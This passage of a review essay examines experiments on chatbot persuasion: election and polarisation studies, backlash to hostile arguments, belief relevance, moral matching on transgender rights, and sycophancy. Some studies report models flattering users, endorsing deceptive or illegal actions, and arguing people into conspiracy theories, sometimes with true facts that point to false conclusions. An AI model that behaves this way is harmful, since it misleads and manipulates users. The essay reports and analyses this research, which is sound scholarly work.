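The gap between the two chatbots in the US was less than a third of the gap in Canada or Poland. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so more facts made little difference. This fits Gerber and Green's formula, in which people who are already certain give new information little weight. One reviewer suggested looking instead at how polarised the countries are and how many parties compete in them.

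The conversations also differed. About half of the Americans discussed a candidate's character, which was less persuasive than discussing policy. But even in the policy conversations, the US gap was only about 3.8 points.

Having many people at the ends of the scale could also have reduced the gap, since only one of the two chatbots can move them much. This could at most halve the gap. If every American had started at an end and every Canadian in the middle, and all were equally persuadable, the Canadian gap would have been twice the American one. It was 3.5 times as large, or 2.6 times counting only the American conversations about policy. So scale limits probably don't explain the whole difference, and preferences between Trump and Harris seem to have been harder to change.

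The ballot measure suggests that the candidates mattered more than the country. Even the strongest American opponents of legal psychedelics moved by about 15 points in the same election season, and most of them had probably heard less about psychedelics than about Trump.

Lin and colleagues used a machine-learning method to search for characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects. Across their experiments, people who were more involved in politics moved less and people who trusted AI moved more, although the chatbots still had a significant effect on highly involved people and on people with little trust in AI. These analyses were exploratory, but the result for political involvement agrees with older research on short messages.

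### Arguing people towards the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) instead had a chatbot try to bring people on both sides to the midpoint. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated US support for Ukraine from 1 (stop all of it) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level, and Walter excluded people who chose it. The rest could talk to GPT-4o for six minutes. In the treatment group, the chatbot used one set of arguments with people below 4 and another with people above it. Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but he instructed it to strengthen people's confidence in the view they already held.

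About 33 percent of the treatment group moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9 percent of the control group. The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 steps more in the treatment group. Most people gave the same answer as before (62 percent of the treatment group and 84 percent of the control group). Those who did move often ended up at the midpoint, which was 7.5 times as common an answer in the treatment group as in the control group after the conversation.

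Most people kept their answer, whatever their starting position. Supporters of Ukraine with stronger views were more likely than others to moderate them. Similar proportions of people who started at 1 and at 7, the two ends of the scale, moved three steps to the midpoint.

This experiment's 1-to-7 scale makes people with extreme views look more persuadable. Someone at 3 or 5 can move only one step closer to 4, while someone at 1 or 7 can move three. If a third of the people at every position accepted the chatbot's recommendation of 4, those at the ends would move three times as far on average as those at 3 or 5. The chatbot also asked for a smaller change from people who wouldn't compromise. Its instructions were to aim for 6 if someone at 7 refused to accept 4, and for 2 if someone refused to leave 1.

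Walter doubts that participants were merely trying to please him. The chatbot's effect was about three times as large as the typical effect of pressure to please the researcher in economics experiments, and he argues that people could have seen either changing their mind or standing firm as the desirable response. The second argument is weak, because the chatbot had instructions to clearly present the moderate position as the best one. Better evidence comes from a later survey, disguised as an unrelated study, in which the effect was still significant.

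### Comparing the chatbot with paid persuaders

In August 2025, Walter compared a similar chatbot with human persuaders and plain text, asking 838 people whether the US should admit fewer immigrants. Some participants talked to the chatbot, some talked to a participant from the opposite side who would earn a dollar for changing their mind, and the rest read the arguments as text. The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.14 steps with the chatbot, 0.10 with the human persuaders and 0.24 with the text. These differences were not statistically significant, and Walter concludes that the chatbot was as effective as the alternatives.

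But every group received arguments, so regression to the mean could explain much of these small shifts, especially since Walter again left out people who answered 4. The paid persuaders moved 0.12 steps towards the midpoint, almost as far as the people who talked to the chatbot. Making the case for compromise may have convinced them, but we can't tell without a control group.

People who started further from the midpoint also moved more towards it, by about 0.18 steps for each extra step of distance. This may not mean they were easier to persuade, because ratings with a retest correlation of about 0.82 would produce the same pattern even if nobody had argued with anyone. The experiment is more informative about how the formats compare, because Walter assigned people to them at random. The chatbot's effect relative to the text was about the same for people far from the midpoint as for people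 close to it. Human persuaders may have done relatively better with people further out, but this could be due to chance.

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 US adults. A chatbot built on GPT-4o-mini argued against the political view on which each person was most polarised, out of four topics that included gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. A control group, of a kind that Walter's second experiment lacked, had a pleasant non-political conversation instead.

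In both experiments, people the chatbot argued with ended up with less extreme views than the control group. One version was firm and direct, while another acknowledged the person's view and asked questions. The second version also left people feeling warmer towards those who disagreed with them and more willing to talk to them. Because the chatbot always argued against a person's most polarised view, the main result shows that such views can move, but not whether they move less than moderate ones.

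### Which firm views moved less?

| Study | Issue | Measure of starting position | Direction of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Elections in the US, Canada and Poland | 0–100 preference between two candidates | Opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved more than supporters, partly because of ceilings and drift |
| Lin and colleagues | Psychedelics ballot measure | Strong opponents, less extreme people, strong supporters | In points, strong opponents moved at least as much as the middle and strong supporters moved less |
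| Walter | US support for Ukraine | 1–7, without people at 4 | People with stronger pro-Ukraine views were more likely to moderate; both ends were equally likely to move three steps |
| Walter | Immigration | Distance from 4 on a 1–7 scale | People further out moved more, but drift could explain it |
| Hruschka and Appel | Four topics, including gun regulation | Each person's most polarised view | Extreme views became less extreme than in the control group |

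Scale limits account for some of the differences in the table, but they don't always work in the same direction. They also make two of the results weak evidence about resistance to persuasion. In the elections, they made supporters of the chatbot's candidate look unresponsive, while in Walter's experiments they limited how far the people nearest the middle could move.

The limits of the rating scale don't explain all of the resistance. Strong supporters of legal psychedelics moved less than people in the middle, Americans hardly changed their minds about Trump and Harris, and people who were certain to vote stayed certain, even though all of them had room to move towards the chatbot's position. However, strong opponents of legal psychedelics moved as much as anyone, so an extreme rating is a poor guide to who will resist. Familiarity with the subject fits the results better. It could explain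 both the small shifts in the presidential race and the smaller effects among people involved in politics, but none of these experiments varied how much participants already knew.

People near the middle also differ from one another. Nai and Vargiu pointed out that a rating of 50 between Harris and Trump could mean that someone likes both equally, dislikes both equally or has no interest in either. Measuring certainty would help tell these people apart. In the Ukraine experiment, Walter asked participants before the conversation how certain they were. Their ratings averaged about 76 out of 100, but his main regression doesn't use them to predict whose views changed.

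## Do people harden their views when the arguments attack what they care about most?

Some people who rate a ballot measure at 0 or 100 have given it little thought. Backlash seems more likely when someone attacks a view that a person has held for years. Since 2010, researchers have disagreed about whether backlash happens even among people with such long-held views.

### The dispute over backlash

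In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published experiments in which correcting a false claim left some people believing it more firmly, which they called the backfire effect. One correction concerned weapons of mass destruction, which US forces had failed to find after invading Iraq in 2003. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) reports that the second Iraq experiment produced a backfire only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important issue. Nyhan and Reifler concluded that backfire depends on how much people care about the issue, but they identified this group after seeing the data, which makes a chance result more likely.

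Other researchers then failed to find the effect, as Velez and Liu recount. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter corrected claims on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people, whose beliefs generally became more accurate. Kathryn Haglin repeated a later experiment by Nyhan and Reifler on the flu vaccine and found no backfire. Guess and Coppock ran one of their three experiments, on gun control, days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when the issue was prominent in the news, and didn't find polarization either. In 2020 Nyhan and Reifler themselves joined Porter and Wood in another study that failed to reproduce the effect.

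Alexander Coppock's 2023 book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, makes a stronger claim, that people across many survey experiments updated in the direction of the evidence by about the same amount wherever they started. Suppose supporters of a policy average 80 and opponents average 30. After an argument against the policy, the supporters might fall to 75 and the opponents to 25. Both groups have moved towards the argument, but they still disagree as much as before. Weighted averaging with a weight of 0.1 would instead predict falls of 8 and 3 points. Effects this small are hard to tell apart without very large samples, so the finding does not fully rule out weighted averaging.

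Coppock's messages left out group cues, such as which party or politician supported the position. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested the effect of adding one. When they told participants that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, opposed a message's position, the message was nearly as persuasive as it was without the cue.

In 1980, before any of these experiments, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that people harden an attitude when it is challenged only if it is deeply held and personally relevant. Defenders of backlash can use this argument to question the experiments, because a topic can dominate the news without mattering much to a given participant. Someone who cares intensely about veterans' hospitals may have little interest in gun control, so a researcher who gives everyone the same topic will mostly be testing attitudes that people can give up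 easily.

### Arguments against a person's own cause

Velez and Liu answered this objection by letting participants choose the topic. In their first experiment, in autumn 2022, 2,141 people from an online panel each wrote a sentence stating their position on a political issue they cared deeply about. GPT-3 turned each sentence into a statement, and participants rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7 and their certainty from 0 to 100. The model also wrote four short arguments for each person's position and four against it. A supporter of universal healthcare, for example, might read that it would cause long waits for non-urgent procedures. Across the first three experiments, participants raised 66 different topics, and none accounted for more than a quarter of the answers.

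The 1,782 people with usable GPT-3 output were randomly assigned to read four supporting arguments, four opposing ones or two of each, and they wrote down their thoughts about each argument. They were also randomly assigned either accuracy instructions, to ignore their feelings and judge whether each statement was true, or directional instructions, not to worry about accuracy and to think about whether the statement fitted their worldview. If motivated reasoning causes backlash, the directional instructions should have encouraged it.

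People who read opposing or mixed arguments agreed with their own position as much afterwards as people who read only supporting ones. The one clear difference was among people given directional instructions, and it went against the theory. Those who read mixed arguments ended up 0.9 points less certain than those who read only supporting ones.

This is weak evidence against hardening, because the scales left almost no room for it. Before reading anything, 89 percent of participants had chosen the maximum of 7 for agreement, and 70 percent had chosen the maximum of 100 for certainty. They also answered the same questions again only a few minutes later, and may have wanted to look consistent.

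### Strong attitudes compared with weak ones

For the second experiment, Velez and Liu measured attitudes a week before the arguments and added a comparison. As well as naming their own issue, participants picked one from a list of ten that they followed but had no strong opinion about. The two kinds of attitude differed in the ways one would hope:

| | Own issue | Issue from the list |
|---|---|---|
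| Average agreement (1–7) | 6.76 | 5.03 |
| Average certainty (0–100) | 96 | 65 |
| Had held the view for more than four years | 76% | 41% |
| Gave the same agreement rating a week later | 81% | 44% |

The 1,313 people who returned read arguments about both issues. On their own issue, their agreement again hardly changed, but their certainty, measured with seven questions and scored from 1 to 9, changed somewhat. Among people given accuracy instructions, those who read only opposing arguments were 0.17 points less certain than those who read only supporting ones. On the issue from the list, the gap was 0.52 points.

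Weak attitudes seem to have moved three times as far as strong ones, but the evidence for this difference is fragile. The two estimates differ by 0.35 points, with a margin of error of about 0.32 if they are independent. People's certainty also varied much more on the issue from the list, so the gap is smaller when measured in standard deviations, with shifts of roughly 0.19 on their own issue and 0.27 on the listed one. The difference disappeared when people received directional instructions. Opposing arguments then lowered certainty by 0.13 points on their own issue and 0.02 on the listed one, and both changes could be due to chance.

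The directional instructions may have made people less responsive, but they didn't cause a backlash. An additional analysis of changes from the first week suggested that opposing arguments had made people less certain, since those who read only supporting arguments had not become more certain.

Participants showed the biases that Taber and Lodge had described, most strongly on their own issue. On a seven-point scale, they rated supporting arguments 2.7 points stronger than opposing ones on their own issue and about half a point stronger on the issue from the list. Opposing arguments also increased dismissive comments by 12 percentage points on people's own issue and 5 on the other. People can therefore disparage and resent an argument without shifting their views away from it, as Gerber and Green's model of discounting allows.

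### Longer and angrier arguments

In their third experiment, with 2,000 people, Velez and Liu used a stronger provocation than a single sentence. Participants read either a paragraph-long "passionate rebuttal" of their own position, written in the first person, or an unrelated news-style text. The rebuttal lowered agreement by 0.51 points on the seven-point scale, or 0.26 standard deviations, but did not change certainty, which was measured with seven questions. Agreement fell about 0.4 points more among the third of participants who knew most about politics than among the third who knew least. This difference only just reached statistical significance, but it is the opposite of what Taber and Lodge's theory predicts.

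A ceiling effect could have inflated this apparent softening. About two-thirds of the comparison group answered 7, the highest possible answer, so if the rebuttal softened some people's views and hardened others', the average would mainly reflect the softening.

Velez and Liu therefore developed two measures that left more room for scores to rise. One asked how willing people were to defend their position in situations such as a live interview or a speech on campus. The other asked what they would accept for its sake, such as losing a friend, going to jail or risking physical harm. Velez and Liu call the second measure "attitude extremity", but it is closer to attitude strength and has little to do with distance from the midpoint of a scale. Fewer than 1 percent of the comparison group scored the maximum on this measure, and about 13 percent did so on willingness to defend.

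In the fourth experiment, with 2,017 people in October 2023, the model wrote an emotional argument that attacked what the person had said. A supporter of free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". The fifth experiment, with 1,922 people, compared such arguments with civil ones. The table shows the effects on the two seven-point measures relative to an unrelated text, with 95 percent margins of error.

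| Argument | Willingness to defend the view | Willingness to bear costs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, fourth experiment | +0.19 (± 0.14) | +0.18 (± 0.12) |
| Hostile, fifth experiment | −0.02 (± 0.18) | +0.20 (± 0.14) |
| Civil, fifth experiment | −0.22 (± 0.18) | +0.09 (± 0.14) |

Three of the four results for hostile arguments show hardening. People became more willing to bear costs both times, but the increase in willingness to defend their view did not recur in the fifth experiment. Civil arguments made people less willing to defend their view. This is better evidence of softening than the third experiment's result because scores on this scale had room to rise or fall.

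Velez and Liu describe hostile arguments as "uniquely polarizing", which slightly overstates the evidence. Civil arguments also raised willingness to bear costs by about half as much, though that increase was too small to distinguish from zero. Assuming the groups in the fifth experiment were of similar size, hostile arguments raised willingness to bear costs by 0.11 points more than civil ones, with a margin of error of about 0.14, and willingness to defend the view by 0.20 points more, with a margin of about 0.18. Tone probably matters, but the direct comparison supports this only for willingness to defend the view.

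These people became more committed to their positions, but the measures can't show whether the positions became more extreme. A supporter of free universities who is angrier and readier to argue in public may want the same policy as before. Velez and Liu suggest that people may match the tone they hear, replying more combatively to an insult. If so, the hardening is partly a response to rudeness and could fade as the annoyance does.

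All five experiments used written arguments that participants couldn't answer, so they are only indirect evidence about conversation. A chatbot could notice irritation and change its approach, or it could keep insulting someone throughout a conversation. Commercial chatbots are usually polite, and even Hruschka and Appel's firm and direct version left people less extreme than a control group. Velez and Liu ran the arguments through content filters and found no derogatory terms, so real abuse might have stronger effects.

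### Why a corrected belief can leave the attitude in place

People can also accept a correction without changing their attitude. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), an early version of a study by Velez, Liu and Clifford, notes that fact-checks reliably change beliefs but have negligible effects on attitudes. It proposes that this depends on belief relevance, which is how much a particular belief bears on a particular attitude.

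Suppose a woman opposes closing her city centre to cars because she believes it would delay ambulances. A chatbot shows her good evidence that shops in car-free streets don't lose trade. She had vaguely assumed that they did, and she changes her mind about the shops. She still opposes the closure because the evidence didn't address her worry about ambulances.

A simple formula expresses the idea:

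change in attitude = weight of the belief × change in the belief

If her belief about shops has a weight of 0.05, a 20-point fall in that belief moves her attitude by 1 point. If her belief about ambulances has a weight of 0.4, the same fall moves it by 8 points. These weights are invented, and real beliefs may not add up so neatly, but the example shows how an experiment can find a large effect on belief and almost none on attitude even if nobody resisted the facts.

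To test this, Velez, Liu and Clifford had a language model interview people about an issue they cared deeply about and identify the "focal belief" each person used to justify their position. Participants then read a counterargument against that belief, one against another relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo text. *Beyond Belief Change*, a Columbia Data Science Institute abstract for an April 2026 talk by Velez, reports results from two large online samples. Both kinds of counterargument weakened the belief they targeted, but attitudes changed more when the target was the focal belief.

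Attitudes changed more when the counterargument attacked the focal belief than when it attacked the other belief, which suggests that the reasons people gave were at least partly the ones that supported their attitude. If people opposed a policy because of identity or instinct and the respectable reasons they offered played no part, refuting those reasons should have left their attitude unchanged. But the comparison shows that relevance made the difference only if the two counterarguments weakened their targets by similar amounts. If the focal belief weakened more, the attitude would change more even if both beliefs were equally important to it.

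Rabb and colleagues studied antisemitic conspiracy theories because these theories are deeply tied to religious, ethnic and ideological identities. Belief relevance may explain why their chatbot weakened belief in them but seems to have improved views of Jews only among people who started with unfavourable ones.

In Velez, Liu and Clifford's experiments, arguments against focal beliefs, like the woman's belief about ambulances, changed people's attitudes more effectively than arguments against beliefs like hers about shops. This complicates the idea that people protect what matters most to them, since she would presumably defend her belief about ambulances harder.

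Research on belief systems points in a similar direction. According to theories of how political attitudes fit together, an attitude linked to many others is central, and those links should make it harder to change. *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* (2023) tested this with moral reframing, or arguing for a position using values the audience already holds. The reframed messages persuaded people in 9 of 12 attempts, and central attitudes were no harder to change than peripheral ones. A later study, *Central Attitudes in Political Belief Systems are More Resistant to Change*, used simulations, surveys of the same people over time and experiments, and found that central attitudes were more stable over time but no less open to persuasion.

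Krosnick and Petty define a durable attitude as one that both persists and resists attempts to change it. An attitude can persist for years without being resistant if it lasts mainly because nobody presents its holder with a good argument against it.

### Moral values and transgender rights

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tried to change attitudes rooted in values by appealing to those values. They modelled their chatbot on deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers hold long, non-judgmental conversations with voters, often on the doorstep. In an earlier field experiment, such conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months, but training and sending out canvassers is expensive.

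In November 2024, participants in the United States answered a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Progressives tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives often give more weight to the other three. Software then randomly assigned 1,430 people to a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o and 1,447 to a control group that went straight to the final questions.

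The chatbot received each person's questionnaire answers and was told to make the case for transgender rights in terms of that person's values. With someone who valued authority, it might cite the position of medical associations. With someone who valued loyalty, it might describe families who had stood by a transgender relative. It was also told to avoid arguing, look for common ground and end by suggesting an action, such as contacting a politician.

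Support rose on every measure straight after the conversation. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), feelings towards transgender people were 3.9 to 5.2 points warmer than in the control group, depending on the statistical method. Agreement with statements about equal rights and legal protection rose by 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations. Willingness to take actions such as signing a petition rose the most, by 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations. The chatbot had just encouraged people to take action, so some may have been repeating what they had said in the conversation.

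More people dropped out of the treatment group (12.2 percent) than the control group (1.5 percent), which could bias the comparison if people hostile to transgender rights were the most likely to leave. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for measured differences between those who left and those who stayed, and the effects held. They also calculated a worst case, in which everyone the conversation drove away would have given the least supportive answers. In that case, willingness to act still rose slightly, by 0.07, but the effect on warmth could have been as low as −2.0 points. The assumption is extreme, because some people surely left out of boredom rather than hostility.

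Without a control conversation, we also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending several minutes on the subject, or from participants' wish to give the answer the chatbot was obviously arguing for.

People who started out colder towards transgender people warmed slightly more. The gain was about half a point smaller for each ten points of initial warmth. Crabtree and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, but weighted averaging predicts the same pattern. Strong initial dislike did not produce a backlash on average.

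For agreement with the statements about rights, people's values mattered more consistently than their initial warmth. Those who placed more weight on purity, loyalty or authority showed smaller gains in agreement. These comparisons were exploratory, and the differences did not appear on every measure. Interest in politics made no significant difference, although politically involved people had moved less in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues.

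### Did the chatbot match people's values?

The smaller gains among people who valued purity, loyalty and authority could reflect firmer resistance, but they could also reflect the arguments the chatbot used. Crabtree and colleagues had a second AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the conversations, and it labelled fairness as the chatbot's main theme in about nine out of ten. GPT-4o did talk somewhat more about loyalty, authority or purity with people who valued them, but it kept returning to fairness and care. The conversation used both of the person's top two values in 36 percent of cases, one in 48 percent and neither in 16 percent. People with conservative values were therefore less likely to hear the arguments planned for them.

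Gains were larger when the conversation featured people's main values. In the treated group, people whose two main values both came up ended up about 4.8 points warmer (margin of error 3.7 points) than people for whom neither did. This difference is as large as the effect of the whole conversation. The analysis adjusted for initial warmth, ideology, engagement and how much people valued care and fairness.

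Even with the adjustment, this is not an experiment on matching, because nobody assigned matched and unmatched conversations at random. The chatbot responded to what people wrote, and someone who was already warming to the subject may have given it more openings to talk about shared values, in which case persuasion would have caused the matching. Crabtree and colleagues therefore call the evidence suggestive.

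Experiments that do assign the type of message at random are less encouraging. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages written by language models on controversial US political issues were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. That study customised its messages differently, so moral matching might still work. To find out, researchers could give people with the same values either matched or mismatched arguments and check that the chatbot followed its instructions.

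### Moral conviction

A person who values fairness may not regard a particular issue as a moral one. Two people could get the same fairness score on Crabtree and colleagues' questionnaire even if one sees transgender rights as a question of right and wrong and the other sees them as a practical matter of how to write the law. Linda Skitka, the psychologist who developed the concept of moral conviction, measures it by asking people how much their position on a specific issue reflects their core moral beliefs.

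People don't necessarily care strongly about an issue just because it is a moral one. The participants in Hong Kong whose moral judgments shifted in Teng and colleagues' experiment were rating short stories about strangers. They could judge a stranger's behaviour to be wrong without having a lasting commitment to the issue.

Chatbot experiments have more often measured importance, certainty and how long people have held a view, which tend to accompany moral conviction, than moral conviction itself. Many of the causes that Velez and Liu's participants named, such as abortion, must have been matters of moral conviction. But some people care deeply about taxes because of their own income, and the experiments didn't separate people like this from those with moral convictions. So although views softened on average after civil arguments, a minority with moral convictions could have stayed where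 they were.

Conway's *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* lists moral conviction among the reasons ChatGPT failed to change people's beliefs, but the experiment was too small to test this.

A direct test would require one or two extra questions before the conversation. Researchers could then compare people who gave the same starting rating and were equally certain, but differed in whether they saw the issue as a matter of right and wrong. If moral conviction blocks persuasion, people who saw it that way should change their views less in response to the same civil arguments. Researchers could also vary the tone to test whether hostile arguments harden the views of these people in particular.

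## Can a chatbot strengthen a view as easily as it weakens one?

In most experiments so far, the chatbot argued against people's existing views. Outside experiments, chatbots are more likely to agree with people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. If agreement strengthens a view as much as counterargument weakens it, ordinary chats could further entrench strongly held views.

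### Confidence that fell but did not rise

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4. They were randomly assigned to conversations in which the model tried to strengthen their view on an issue such as housing or immigration, tried to weaken it, or talked about something non-political. People became less confident after the model argued against their view, but no more confident after it argued in favor. Sevi and Mekik report an average fall of about 4 percentage points and call the effects modest in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment. The experiment measured confidence, so some people may have become less sure of a position without changing it.

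A ceiling effect could produce this asymmetry by itself, because many people with strong views already give the maximum answer for confidence, as most of Velez and Liu's participants did. If GPT-4's arguments could shift confidence by 4 points in either direction, but half of the participants started at the maximum, the average could fall by 4 points but rise by only 2. With about 650 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about as large as that rise, so researchers could easily miss it unless they adjusted for starting confidence.

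Bayes' rule predicts some asymmetry even without a ceiling. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that her view is right, or odds of 9 to 1. Evidence that is twice as likely if she is right as if she is wrong raises the odds to 18 to 1, or 95 percent. Equally strong evidence against her view lowers them to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent. Her confidence rises 5 points or falls 8, although she treats both pieces of evidence alike. Someone who starts at 50 percent would move 17 points either way. The woman has also probably heard the best arguments for her side already, in which case hearing them from a chatbot gives her little new evidence.

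Comparing people who start with the same moderate confidence could rule out some of these explanations. If GPT-4 still lowered their confidence more than it raised it, neither the limit of the confidence scale nor Bayes' rule could explain the difference.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Other researchers did find that chatbots can strengthen views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with chatbots that validated people's views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effects. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes. Validation only made the conversations more enjoyable, so flattery alone may do little to entrench a view.

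In Conlon and Schwardmann's more cautious account of this research, standard models had no effect on attitudes, and models explicitly told to agree or disagree shifted them only sometimes.

Their own experiment on everyday and economic decisions suggests why a standard model might not entrench people's views. The model gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but still drew people with opposite leanings closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the reverse. A version instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning brought them together less, but did not leave them significantly further apart than people who had no chat.

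People also became more confident that their decision was best, even as their choices moved away from what they first leaned towards. However, most were new to the problem, such as how to divide three dollars with a stranger, so they had no long-standing view to defend.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot about political issues they had chosen as important to them. The chatbot posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either shared their position or opposed it. Afterwards, the groups did not differ in how extreme their own positions were. However, people who met an agreeing chatbot from the other party felt about 4 points warmer towards that party than people who met an agreeing one from their own. The chatbot was instructed only to voice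 a position in up to four exchanges, which may be a weaker push than an instruction to persuade.

A smaller experiment found the same asymmetry as the GPT-4 study. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people talked with a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or gave both sides, then had an online discussion with another person. Those the chatbot had opposed were the most likely to revise their opinion during that discussion. Those it had supported used more agreeable language with their partner. With fewer than 30 people per group on average, the experiment could easily have missed a modest strengthening effect.

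### Raising belief in people who are unsure

Ceilings matter much less for people who start near the middle. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They kept only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

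| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without most of its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the difference between raising and lowering belief was small enough to be due to chance. Both experiments measured change from before to after the conversation, because they had no neutral control group. If belief would have drifted down by 2 points anyway, the first chatbot raised it by about 16 points and lowered it by about 10. Drift can't explain the 26-point gap between the two groups, but the two effects were similar in size only if there was little drift. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues expected almost no drift, because control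 groups in similar studies had hardly changed.

Debunking caused very large changes more often than arguing for the theory did. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people's belief ratings fell by at least 40 points after the chatbot argued against the theory, while 7 percent rose that far after it argued for the theory. The scale explains part of this difference, because a person must start at 60 or below to rise 40 points and at 40 or above to fall that far. The average start was 55, with a standard deviation of about 11, so if the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about 90 percent of people had room for the fall and two-thirds had room for the rise. Among people with enough room, the shares would be about 18 percent for debunking and 10 percent for arguing in favour, so debunking would still cause large changes more often.

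After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. The correction came only minutes after the new beliefs had formed, and it included an admission of deception. Neither is likely to be true for a belief that someone has picked up from a chatbot and held for months.

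Instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds but left debunking about as effective as before. The rise shrank partly because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points. When it did promote the theory, it still had nearly two-thirds of its earlier effect, because it could select true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. Even without the accuracy instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

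Debunking a theory and promoting it also had different effects on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok had promoted the theory, the share rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. A chatbot may therefore strengthen people's private belief in a theory without making them more willing to support it publicly.

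None of these participants was a convinced believer or sceptic. The believers in the 2024 debunking experiments started at about 84 out of 100 on average, so a chatbot promoting their theories could have raised that average by at most 16 points. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that moves someone from 55 to 69 would move a believer from 90 to only 94 and a sceptic from 5 to only 9. These figures are a rough guide, because ratings near the ends of the scale don't follow the rule closely. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues leave to future research whether a chatbot can entrench believers or make sceptics less sure.

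### Arguing for one's own side

A chatbot can also agree or disagree with a person regardless of which side that person argues. Psychologists have long found that people who argue against their own view can persuade themselves, and classroom debates in which students defend the other side have reduced polarisation. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether this works with a chatbot. They assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. 469 of them argued with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone.

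Zhu and colleagues found the opposite of what they had predicted. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view. The gap between their feelings about people who agreed with them and people who disagreed also shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more.

The chatbot always argued against the side the person took, so people who defended their own view heard a fluent case against it, while people who played devil's advocate heard the chatbot defend what they really thought. People who defended their view to the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who defended it in an essay. This suggests that the chatbot's counterarguments softened their views, rather than the act of stating their own case. Only a few dozen people wrote such essays, so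 this estimate is imprecise.

People playing devil's advocate changed their opinions no more with the chatbot than by writing alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a knowledgeable partner support their real view discouraged these people from reconsidering it. About 17 percent of them also failed to argue their assigned side, which would have weakened any self-persuasion. The comparison shows that views in this group softened less, but it doesn't show that anyone's view became more extreme.

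### When the chatbot gives way

A chatbot that starts out opposing someone can end up partly agreeing with them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the positions of both the participant and the chatbot. They recruited 266 people and gave each one a controversial topic, such as whether high schools should require community service. After exclusions, the analysis covered 166 conversations with GPT-4o, which took the opposite side from the participant. A control group of 83 read a fixed opposing statement and could search the web.

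On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after talking to a standard chatbot and 0.93 after talking to one that had personal information about them. The control group changed by 0.75, and the differences were not significant. The standard chatbot's position changed by 1.19 points and the personalized chatbot's by 1.48, mostly towards neutral. Among the conversations that narrowed the gap between person and chatbot, the chatbot moved more in 89 and the person moved more in 36.

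These figures don't show that the participants couldn't be persuaded. Reading the fixed statement may have moved people too, and the measure counted changes in either direction, including chance ones. The model's starting position was also near one end of the scale, so it had little room to move except towards the participant. But people and chatbots began about 3.5 points apart out of a possible 4, so most participants also held fairly extreme positions, and the model's position still changed more than theirs.

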